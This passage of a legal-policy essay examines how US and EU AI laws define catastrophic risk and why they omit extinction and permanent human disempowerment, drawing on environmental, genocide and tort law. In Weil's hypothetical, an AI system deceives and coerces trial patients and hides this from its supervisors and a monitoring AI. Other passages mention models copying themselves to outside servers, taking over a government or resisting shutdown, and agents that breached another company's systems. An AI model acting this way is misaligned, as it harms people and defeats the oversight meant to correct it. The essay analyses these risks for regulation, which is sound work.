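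In words, this is close to what a law on irreversible harm would need. In practice, both dimensions measure money. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They used the cost to score severity, then used the same figure for persistence because the sources rarely gave enough detail to estimate it separately. The score is

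100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

The upper limit of Deviation is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. Stix and colleagues derived the dollar figure from a billion-dollar threshold in a 2011 US assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation.

A $30 billion blackout that engineers fix within a week scores 71 for persistence. A permanent loss of control that costs $1 billion scores only 61, which makes it a Deviation, even though nobody can ever contain it. The fifteen-year scenario has no obvious cost to enter, because the economy grew.

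Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the two dimensions are not always equivalent, and invite better methods. They also exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain. A legislature could keep their verbal definition of persistence and grade each case by whether anyone could still regain control and how long it would take. This would work much better for an AI system that had escaped, but it would not help with the gradual disempowerment scenario, in which no system ever left its operator's control.

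### Competition, labour, electoral and constitutional law

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management has to happen downstream, where society adopts AI. Other areas of law already apply to the banks, employers and government departments that made the decisions in the scenario.

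US competition law lets regulators challenge a merger whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" before any harm occurs. They could use this power to stop one company from buying up the suppliers of AI to every bank and government department. But the scenario could happen just as easily with twenty suppliers, since competition is what pushes companies to replace people. Competition law might even make prevention harder, because regulators could prosecute the banks as a cartel if they all agreed to keep human loan officers.

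Labour law could slow the early steps. Unions can bargain over AI, as Hollywood's writers did, and legislators could require employers to consult their staff before automating decisions. These protections depend partly on the threat of a strike, so they would weaken as employers needed fewer workers. Electoral law can limit AI-generated campaign material and protect the vote count. But it has no remedy for what happened in the scenario, where the votes were counted honestly and the winning party could not carry out its promise.

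Constitutional law addresses the loss of human power more directly. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) cites Pennsylvania's constitution, under which all power is inherent in the people, who have an "inalienable and indefeasible right to alter, reform or abolish their government". Kentucky and Texas have similar clauses. A citizen could argue that this right is empty if the state cannot function without AI systems that its officials don't understand. The state would answer that people can still vote for change, and a court might well agree.

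Another argument would rely on the limits on giving public power to private parties. The US Supreme Court enforced such a limit in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), when it struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. A judge might extend this reasoning to a department that let a supplier's AI write its rules. A constitutional amendment could set a clearer limit by reserving decisions such as passing laws and sentencing criminals for people with enough time and information to make them properly.

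These laws seem more promising than an AI catastrophe statute for addressing gradual disempowerment, mainly because they regulate the users of AI and don't depend on a disaster. An AI statute could still help by requiring developers to report how customers use their models, since a union or a single department sees only part of that use.

Competition between countries would remain a problem. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more the limits slow growth, the stronger the incentive to get around them. If only some countries adopt them, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. Jedlička's prediction that countries will follow different paths is somewhat encouraging. If even one prosperous country kept people in charge of its courts and government departments, others would have a working example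 to copy, and might find it easier to reverse their own loss of human control.

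## Environmental and international law on permanent and total loss

Lawful acts can together cause a permanent loss, even without AI. Climate change results from car journeys, cement works and power stations, most of them legal, yet courts have found that governments must act to prevent it. Environmental law has used irreversibility as a test for decades, and the EU's Code of Practice for AI now does so to a limited extent. International criminal law defines the destruction of whole groups of people. Judges and officials have had to work out what these terms mean in practice.

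### "Serious or irreversible damage"

In the *Trail Smelter* award of 1941, which concerned fumes drifting from Canada into the United States, arbitrators held that a state must not let its territory be used to cause serious injury in another where there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. Waiting for such evidence is tolerable if the polluter can pay for the damage afterwards, but much less so for a country that may disappear under the sea. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, told climate negotiators in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) compares this with the case for regulating AI before anyone can prove that it threatens humanity.

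The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, a statement of principles that governments adopted in 1992. It states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments "shall not" use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective protection of the environment. The UN climate convention of the same year, a binding treaty, uses the same threshold but replaces "shall not" with "should not".

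The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, applied these texts in a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which carries authority but is not binding. The judges took their facts from the UN's panel of climate scientists, which finds that many changes will be irreversible "on centennial to millennial time scales". An ice sheet might grow back in ten thousand years, so "irreversible" here means that recovery would take longer than a stated period. Scientists can also measure the change against a known starting point. Foster notes in *Science and the Precautionary Principle* that the court relied, for example, on the finding that greenhouse gas concentrations are higher than at any time in at least 800,000 years.

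A state that disregards plausible signs of such damage breaches its duty of due diligence. States must pass and enforce rules, including for private companies, and look for the scientific information they lack. They must do what they reasonably can, but they don't have to succeed. The effort required rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm, so a threat to everyone demands more than an equally likely threat to sixty people.

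The court also held that the duty applies when many states cause the harm together and nobody can identify each state's share. If the same rule covered AI, a government in the fifteen-year scenario could not excuse itself on the grounds that other countries were automating too. But the duty concerns environmental harm, and a loss of human influence need not cause any.

### Irreversible commitments in US environmental review

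The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the effects of major actions before taking them. The study must cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of federal resources. Agencies usually treat a loss as irreversible if nobody can restore the resource, as with mined ore or an extinct species. They treat it as irretrievable if people lose the use of the resource for a time, as when a road takes forest out of timber production.

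Courts have developed a more useful test for deciding when the study is due. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a federal appeals court considered oil and gas leases in Montana's national forests. Some leases let the government forbid all disturbance of the surface later, so selling them committed it to nothing. In the others, the government gave up that power. The court held that selling these was an irreversible commitment, so the agencies had to complete the study first. The test was whether the government could still refuse to allow surface disturbance, so the judges didn't need to predict whether anyone would find oil.

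This test would suit AI well because a regulator could recognize the publication of a model's weights as irreversible without forecasting any casualties. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not after it has published the weights.

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency that has properly studied an irreversible project may still approve it. The Act also covers only federal actions, so it would not apply to a company's own decision to publish a model. A federal licence, such as the one the MONITOR Act would require, might count as a federal action. Even then, the agency would have to consider only effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment, as the Supreme Court held in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). Extinction could meet that condition, but a loss of political influence probably could not.

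*Safeguarding the Far Future* (Arvidsson, 2023) examines *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, in which two plaintiffs used the Act to try to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, on the ground that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Two courts rejected the case without having to decide whether the collider was safe. A court in Hawaii dismissed it in 2008 because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the project. An appeals court added in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm gave the plaintiffs no right to sue.

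Arvidsson points out that a judge in such a case depends on the same small group of experts whose work is in dispute, and that nobody may be able to quantify the risk. He proposes that courts or regulators instead examine how reliable the safety assessment is, by asking whether its authors were biased or relied on flawed or incomplete information. A judge could apply this approach to an AI developer's own risk report without having to estimate the chance of extinction.

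### Destroying a group "in whole or in part"

The Genocide Convention of 1948 covers killing and certain other acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, "in whole or in part". It sets no minimum number of victims. International courts require the targeted part to be substantial, and consider its importance to the group as well as its size. In the *Krstić* case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the Muslims of Srebrenica were a substantial part of Bosnia's Muslims, although they made up less than 3% of them. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 men and boys there. The appeals judges considered how losing so many men affected the community's ability to have children and survive, and concluded that the killings potentially consigned it "to extinction".

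A proportional test covers losses that a fixed threshold excludes. Killing all 45 members of an isolated people would destroy the entire group but fall below SB 53's casualty threshold.

The Genocide Convention would still fit AI catastrophes badly, mainly because it requires intent. A developer who carelessly released a model that killed everyone would not have intended to destroy any group. Someone who wanted to kill all of humanity would intend to destroy every nation, but a court would have to decide whether that person had targeted any nation "as such", as the Convention requires. The destruction must also be physical or biological. The drafters left out cultural genocide, so a people that survives but loses its language and institutions has not suffered genocide in law. Permanent disempowerment would fall outside the definition for much the same reason.

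Individuals who commit genocide face prosecution, and states have a duty to prevent it. In its 2007 judgment in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice held that this duty begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. A state can't defend itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. However, the court held that a state breaches the duty only if genocide takes place. If a duty to prevent human extinction had the same terms, no court could ever rule on a breach, because none would exist after the extinction.

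### The proposed crime of ecocide

In 2021 a panel of lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation proposed a new crime for the International Criminal Court. It would cover unlawful or wanton acts by someone who knows there is a substantial likelihood of "severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment". Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally put the idea to the court's member states in 2024.

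Under the panel's definition, damage is long-term if it is irreversible or if nature cannot repair it within a reasonable time. Judges would presumably rely on ecologists to compare the damaged area with its earlier condition and estimate how long recovery would take. The judges would not have to wait for the outcome, because the crime is knowingly creating the danger. The executive or official responsible could go to prison if convicted.

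This is a better model for AI than genocide, since it punishes recklessness and can apply before the damage occurs. The "substantial likelihood" requirement is a problem, though, because an executive who believed a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone would have a strong defence, despite the scale of the harm. The definition of "wanton" also requires the expected damage to be clearly excessive compared with the social and economic benefits, so a court would face the same question as the FRONTIER Act's evaluators about whether to count future people.

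### Future freedom in the German climate decision

In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a law that required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, but left cuts after that largely unspecified. The judges started from an official expert council's estimate that Germany could emit 6.7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards and still do its share to keep warming to about 1.75°C. The law would have let the country use nearly all of this by 2030, leaving less than one gigatonne for all later years, little more than a year's emissions at the 2020 rate.

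Almost everything people do involves some emissions, so the court reasoned that the government would later have to restrict people's freedom drastically. The emissions were also irreversible in practice, since nobody could remove the gas from the air on the necessary scale. The court held that the law already threatened the future freedom of the people who brought the case. Because they were alive, the judges did not have to give rights to people not yet born. The court ordered parliament to set targets beyond 2030, and parliament soon moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

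The decision is the closest of these examples to permanent disempowerment, because the court was protecting freedom and did not require anyone to have died or lost property. In the fifteen-year scenario, a young citizen could argue in 2033 that by letting AI replace its officials, the government was using up freedoms she would need later.

She would have trouble proving it. The German judges could subtract planned emissions from a budget, but nobody can calculate how many officials a government can replace before voters lose the power to change course.

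### Do states already have a duty to prevent extinction?

Druzin and colleagues argue that existing international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They apply the precautionary principle because experts disagree about whether the threat is real and waiting for proof could be fatal. The right to life, which they regard as binding on every state, requires governments to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats that come from private companies or cross borders. They conclude that states must assess the danger, regulate AI development and cooperate. They would also make developers prove that their products are safe, though they concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support.

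The argument from the right to life has some support. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, stated that governments can violate the right by ignoring a threat even if nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues add that the threat need not be imminent, citing *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the committee considered sea level rise 10 to 15 years away. But the committee found no violation of the right to life in that case, partly because Australia still had time to act, and a government could argue that it also has time to act on AI.

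The argument also addresses only some of the concerns of writers on existential risk. Druzin and colleagues discuss a future in which people have lost control of a powerful AI that still promotes human welfare. They say people in that world would lose agency in many ways, but they do not class the outcome as catastrophic. On their reasoning, the right to life would not support a duty to prevent this outcome, because everyone is alive. The same treaty's rights to self-determination and to take part in public affairs might be a better basis for such a duty.

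### Is precaution a general principle of law?

The weakest step in the argument for applying precaution to AI is the claim that precaution is a general principle of international law. If it is, it applies to AI even without a treaty extending it there. If it belongs only to environmental law and a few related fields, states can reply that they never agreed to apply it to software.

Druzin and colleagues rely on the many environmental and public health treaties that use the principle, and on EU courts, which treat it as a general principle of EU law. They cite contrary authorities in their footnotes. The World Trade Organization's appeals body found in 1998 that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. A trade panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie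 Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that its reach in general international law was "restricted to the environment".

The ICJ's climate opinion, which came out after the article, helps them only a little. It treats precaution as a "guiding principle" for interpreting other rules and as part of the duty to prevent environmental harm. In both roles, precaution affects how a state must carry out a duty it already has. Völkerrechtsblog's *Climate Advisory Opinions and the Emergence of General Principles* (2026) argues that precaution is gradually becoming a general principle, but acknowledges that neither the ICJ nor the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has called it one.

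There is also a dispute about how such principles come to exist. The United Nations' *General principles of law* (2025), a set of draft conclusions from its International Law Commission, requires recognition "by the community of nations". A principle can come from national legal systems or form within the international system. Precaution would be hard to establish by the first route, since US regulators, for example, usually weigh costs against benefits. The second route is controversial. A United Nations record of the Commission's debates includes the objection that there is no clear method for distinguishing these principles from custom, which requires consistent state practice and a belief that the practice is legally required. The UAE Mission to the UN warned that the proposed method could bypass those requirements.

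The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025) found that international law already prohibits massive and irreversible damage to the environment, and that this prohibition is peremptory, meaning that states cannot agree to set it aside. The court reasoned that every other fundamental right depends on a habitable planet, so the law would defeat itself if it allowed people to make the planet uninhabitable. Human extinction from AI would make those rights equally worthless, so the same reasoning seems to apply.

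Few states are likely to accept that extension soon. According to Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025), no international court had explicitly recognized such a prohibition before. I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* reports that the judges were divided on some of the opinion's most ambitious points. Verfassungsblog (2026) calls the finding the opinion's "most legally audacious" contribution with respect to the sources of law.

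The claim that precaution is a general principle therefore looks more like a proposal than a description of current law. A narrower version of the argument may hold without that principle. If the right to life requires governments to respond to foreseeable threats, a government with leading AI companies should at least investigate whether their models could kill everyone. This duty would still be hard to enforce, because the United States has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

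### Baselines and measurable losses

Irreversibility works as a legal test when people know what the world was like before and can measure what has been lost. Climate scientists have temperature records, foresters can count trees, and the German court had a figure in gigatonnes. Human extinction meets both conditions, since the baseline is about eight billion living people and the loss is all of them. The difficulty is estimating its probability.

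Disempowerment has no agreed baseline or measure of loss yet, because the available economic and political figures are at best indirect evidence. Courts therefore could not apply a ban on "irreversible human disempowerment" the way they apply environmental law.

Control over a particular institution is easier to assess. Before an AI system takes over a power grid, the law identifies the people in charge, and engineers can check whether those people can shut the system down. As in *Conner v. Burford*, the test would be whether someone still has the power to refuse.

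### A sample clause

A legislature could build on this by adding a second category to SB 53's definition:

> "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to (a) more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident; or (b) an irreversible loss of lawful human control over an essential public function serving more than one million people, whether or not anyone is injured, and whether the loss arises from one incident or several. A loss of control is irreversible if the people lawfully responsible for the function before the loss, or their lawful successors, could not regain control within five years by reasonably available means.

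The law would also have to list the essential functions, which might include legislating, running the courts, commanding the armed forces and supplying electricity.

| Event | Part (a) | Part (b) |
|---|---|---|
| An accident kills 60 people | Yes | No |
| A $30 billion blackout that engineers fix in a week | Yes | No |
| A pandemic kills everyone | Yes | Yes |
| An AI system takes over a government and nobody dies | Only if damage exceeds $1 billion | Yes |
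| A small group seizes power with an obedient model | Only if there are enough casualties or damage | Yes, if nobody can remove the group |
| The fifteen-year scenario | No | Doubtful |

Extinction meets part (b) because nobody would be left to regain control. Unlike SB 53, the clause therefore separates extinction from an accident that kills sixty people. The distinction would matter only if the law attached stricter duties to part (b), such as a ban on release until the developer had reduced the risk.

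Developers and regulators would have to apply part (b) before any loss occurred, since waiting five years to see whether people regained control would defeat its purpose. They could examine whether a model can copy itself to outside servers, whether officials have backup systems, and whether staff can run the service without AI in a drill. They would disagree about what counts as "reasonably available means". A developer might claim that no loss was irreversible because the army could always bomb the data centres. A regulator could answer that a remedy is not reasonably available if it would cut off a country's electricity for months.

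Five years is a compromise between certainty and usefulness. If people have the same chance r of regaining control each year, the chance that they still lack it after T years is

(1 − r)^T

If people had a 10% chance of regaining control each year, they would still lack it after five years in 59% of cases, but after fifty years in only 0.5%. With a 1% chance, the figures are 95% and 61%. A five-year test would therefore include many losses that people would eventually reverse. A fifty-year test would exclude most of these, but no developer could credibly forecast that far ahead. The shorter period seems better for a duty to take precautions, and the longer one might suit a severe criminal penalty.

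The clause would still probably not cover the fifteen-year scenario. Officials remain legally in charge throughout, and until the late 2030s they could take back control with some difficulty. By 2042 a court might agree that they no longer could, but causation would still be hard to establish because no single developer's model was decisive. In 2027, when precautions would have been easiest, the loss might not have been foreseeable enough for the clause to apply.

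## Why the laws leave out extinction and disempowerment

SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act have no clause on irreversible loss of control, though a legislature could write one in a few sentences. Commentators have suggested several reasons for the omission. Courts can't compensate anyone after an extinction, and experts disagree about how likely one is. The law also mostly protects people who are already alive, and politicians need definitions that their colleagues will vote for.

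### What the drafters have said

Senator Wiener told NBC News that SB 1047 was "more of a liability-focused bill" and SB 53 "more focused on transparency", as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Governor Newsom called for better evidence when he vetoed SB 1047. Neither statement explains why the definitions don't mention extinction.

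At least one drafter takes the possibility seriously. Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, which describes the risks of the most advanced AI as "plausibly existential". His law relies on a casualty threshold, though he may have become more worried since he wrote it.

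The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act and S. 2938 both mention existential risk in provisions that tell the government to study it. The term does not appear in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, where the definition of catastrophic risk determines what companies must assess and disclose. This pattern suggests that drafters are reluctant to make a company's duties depend on a forecast about all of humanity, but several different motives could have produced it.

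### No one to sue, and no one able to pay

Tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause, works only if a victim can sue and a defendant can pay. Human extinction would leave no victim, defendant or court. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, describe the same obstacle in contract law. They think letting AI systems make contracts could reduce the risk of conflict, because people and AI systems would both gain from trade. But a contract in which they promised not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, they write, because after a breach "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue".

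Disasters that leave most people alive can cause a similar problem. A company that can't pay the full damages it owes is "judgment-proof", and any further harm costs it nothing. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars and two ways to release a model. One carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars in damage, and the other a 1% risk of five trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so if it is liable however careful it was, it has a financial reason to choose the second release when that one is more profitable.

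A negligence rule, which makes the developer pay only if it was careless, would help somewhat, because the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. But Ramakrishnan thinks any kind of liability discourages companies from investigating their own risks, because plaintiffs can use the results against them. A company that already expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

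A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would hold all frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay, much as American insurers cover the policies of a failed competitor. This would give each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But it would still be useless after extinction, and five companies together can pay perhaps five times as much as one, which would cover only a small part of damage in the tens of trillions of dollars.

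### Punitive damages for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after the worst catastrophes, so Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts charge developers for the risk of them when something smaller goes wrong. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines an AI system recruiting patients for a trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system monitoring it. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm.

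Ordinary compensation would come to $10 million. But the system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more ambitious goal might have led to something much worse. Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe causing $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is

0.002 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $2,000,000,000

Each patient would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. If companies expected awards this large, they would have a reason to prevent catastrophes that nobody could ever make them pay for.

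American courts would find this hard to accept. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. It had upheld an award of 526 times the compensation in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage than it did, which supports Weil's argument. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case, and almost everyone a catastrophe would have harmed falls into that group. Weil accepts that the barriers are formidable and thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to remove them.

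*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises the constitutional problem and adds three practical objections. Smaller harms that reliably indicate a catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Different juries would produce very different estimates of that risk. And the threat of a large but unpredictable award might lead a company to spend more on lawyers than on safety. Weil answers concerns like the one about juries by arguing that regulators also have to estimate these risks, at least implicitly, and have to do so earlier, without a jury's knowledge of how one system failed.

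The proposal also depends on near misses happening. In *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024), he concedes that it wouldn't work for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning. The arithmetic shows why. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe, H the harm it would cause, and q the chance that a near miss happens and leads to a successful lawsuit. For the developer to bear the full expected cost in advance, the award has to be

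p × H / q

In the drug trial example, $2 billion is enough if q is 1. If there is only a one-in-ten chance of a near miss and a successful lawsuit, the award has to be $20 billion. At one in a hundred, it has to be $200 billion, which might well bankrupt the developer and bring back the problem the award was supposed to solve.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance coverage that increases with the capabilities of their models, so that a cautious insurer would have to approve each release. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could do this well, because insurers have struggled with the simpler problem of cyberattacks. They lacked data on how often attacks happened, did not foresee the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many premiums. They still assess most customers by questionnaire and set prices largely by revenue and industry, so a company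 that improves its security often pays no less. Insurers would have even less data on AI catastrophes.

Trout prefers a fee that developers would pay to the government before each large training run, based on a survey in which experts and developers estimate the risk. To encourage honesty, the government would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. The fee wouldn't depend on near misses, but someone would have to put a price on extinction. The US Department of Transportation values one life at $13 million. At that rate, eight billion lives are worth $104 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-million risk would cost the developer $104 billion, and few training runs could go ahead with a fee that large.

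Ramakrishnan argued in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but by 2026 had concluded that regulators must also act before harm occurs, because highly dangerous capabilities were emerging.

These problems are a good reason not to rely on lawsuits to prevent extinction, but they explain the wording of SB 53 less well, because a company can publish a risk assessment before release without the measurable harm that a court needs to award damages. The focus on measurable damage in SB 53 may come from SB 1047, where penalties for harm mattered more.

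### Is extinction too speculative?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case against basing policy on estimates of existential risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) starts from the principle that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that wants to stop companies from publishing their models must therefore be able to explain why the danger is real, and an expert's probability estimate does not explain that.

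They describe three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can use past cases, as car insurers do, but no species has ever lost control of its own AI. A forecaster can also use a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones happen, whereas nobody has a comparable model of AI development and politics. That leaves personal judgement, and the judgements differ enormously. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade each other about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

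| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasters with strong track records | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Track records don't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. The second would greatly exaggerate every rare danger, but under one common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to join the groups that make them.

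Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), calls a risk speculative if further research could show that it is zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more observations then resolved the question. The essay also treats catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful aims of its own, as speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system that misbehaves to fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones.

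Events have partly confirmed this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face failed early, but they did so during testing, when OpenAI had not trusted them with anything important, and they still reached another company's systems.

Supporters of stricter laws reply that a low probability is no reason to ignore an extreme harm. Even the median estimate among the more sceptical forecasters, 0.38%, implies about 30 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive now. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs whatever they give up by believing. The comparison is fair when the probability is minute and the stakes are infinite, but here the probability is a few tenths of a percent and the stakes are finite. The better objection is that nobody knows whether 0.38%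 is close to correct.

That uncertainty doesn't favour either side. A reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that if forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own suggestion that restricting AI would increase existential risk. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, argues that because nobody can know the costs and benefits of AI with certainty, governments should take precautions early and regulate the technology as well as its uses. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the expertise to oversee very powerful AI, so they can't wait until it exists to start.

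Much of the disagreement is about what to do with the uncertainty. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand shocks and recover from them. According to Downes, who disagrees with the essay, its objections to stronger measures are that they respond to anticipated harm, restrict people who are not directly responsible for it, and bypass the normal processes of government. Resilience is a sensible response to cyberattacks and job losses, but it works less well for existential catastrophe, because by definition humanity doesn't recover from one.

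Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting people on the basis of guesses, but they support transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they think would help whatever the future of AI. SB 53 consists mostly of measures like these. A requirement to test whether a model resists shutdown, and to publish the results, would not depend on an estimate of the chance of extinction. The dispute over probabilities therefore helps explain why the laws don't ban dangerous models, but not why a disclosure law should leave out permanent loss of control.

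### People who don't exist yet

Most legal rights belong to particular people. A murder needs a victim, and someone who sues usually has to show an injury of their own. People who are never born cannot sue, so humanity's lost potential has no obvious claimant.

Economic analysis can make distant harm look small even when it does count future people. US agencies usually discount future costs, which means that they give a harm less weight the later it occurs. The present value of a harm H that occurs in t years, at an annual discount rate r, is

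H / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 3% a year, preventing $1 billion of harm 200 years from now justifies spending up to about $2.7 million today. At 7%, another rate that US agencies have used, it justifies spending only up to about $1,300.

Discounting future harm can be reasonable for ordinary damage. If the government invested $2.7 million at 3%, it would have about $1 billion in 200 years to compensate the victims. Future generations may also be much richer than people today, so a dollar would matter less to them. Neither reason applies after an existential catastrophe. A compensation fund is useless if nobody is left to receive it, and people living under a permanent dictatorship may well be poorer than their ancestors.

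But discounting is a poor explanation for why the laws don't mention extinction, because many people who worry about AI think a catastrophe could come within decades. At a 3% annual discount rate, a harm ten years away keeps about 74% of its weight, so eight billion deaths would still count as roughly six billion. SB 53 doesn't discount casualties at all. Discounting has more effect on how much weight an evaluator gives to the generations who would have come later, a question the FRONTIER Act's balancing test leaves open.

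Laws can protect people in the very distant future when legislators require it. In *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA* (2004), a federal appeals court rejected a safety standard for the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada because it applied for only 10,000 years. Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to follow scientific advice, and the scientists had found that radiation doses might peak much later. The agency's revised standard covers a million years. But nobody can model a political system the way geologists can model how water carries radioactive material through rock.

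Law professors appear to want much more protection of this kind. For a 2021 paper, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked 516 of them across the English-speaking world how much the law protects different groups and how much it should. The professors wanted people living more than a century from now to have over three times the protection they thought the law provides, or roughly as much as they thought it already gives people alive today. About 72% considered law one of the most predictable and feasible ways to influence the long-term future, and they thought environmental and constitutional law especially promising. The answers were similar across ages, genders and political views.

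Professors who care about future generations may have been more likely to answer the survey, and unlike legislators, they were not voting on a bill that would cost constituents money. The survey still makes it harder to argue that protecting future people is foreign to legal thinking. Legislators may have left future people out for more practical reasons.

### Ridicule, jurisdiction and votes

Mentioning human extinction can make a bill sound like science fiction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare forecasts of extinction to predictions that aliens will land, and a legislator with other priorities might want to avoid that comparison.

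SB 1047 never mentioned extinction, but that did not protect it from criticism over existential risk. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that his bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored harms that AI was demonstrably causing. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that many scholars opposed the bill because its justification failed to persuade anyone who did not already accept its "unstated premises". Leaving a well-known motive out of a definition may make opponents more suspicious. SB 53 has a similar definition and became law, so Wiener's move away from liability probably mattered more than his choice of words.

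Limits on state power can't be the main reason the laws leave out extinction and disempowerment, because Congress has wider powers than any state and the FRONTIER Act still copied California's threshold. California can't conduct foreign policy or regulate the armed forces, which helps to explain SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity. But a state can protect its residents from products that also affect people elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. Human extinction would kill all 39 million Californians, so the state has an interest in preventing it.

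A more practical attraction of a fifty-casualty threshold is that people can support it for different reasons. One legislator may be thinking of a terrorist with a pathogen, another of a cyberattack on a hospital, and a third of human extinction. They don't have to agree on which is most likely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a rule without settling the deeper question behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly urge policymakers to prefer measures that people with very different values can accept. No drafter is on record giving this reason for the threshold, but it fits the definition's spread from California to other states and to Congress.

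The September 2026 letter suggests that talking about extinction has become less politically risky. The twenty organizations that signed it included groups that focus on catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, which works on marriage and childhood. The letter cites that summer's incidents with AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts. If a coalition this broad can call the risks "plausibly existential", a legislator could presumably do the same without losing every moderate ally.

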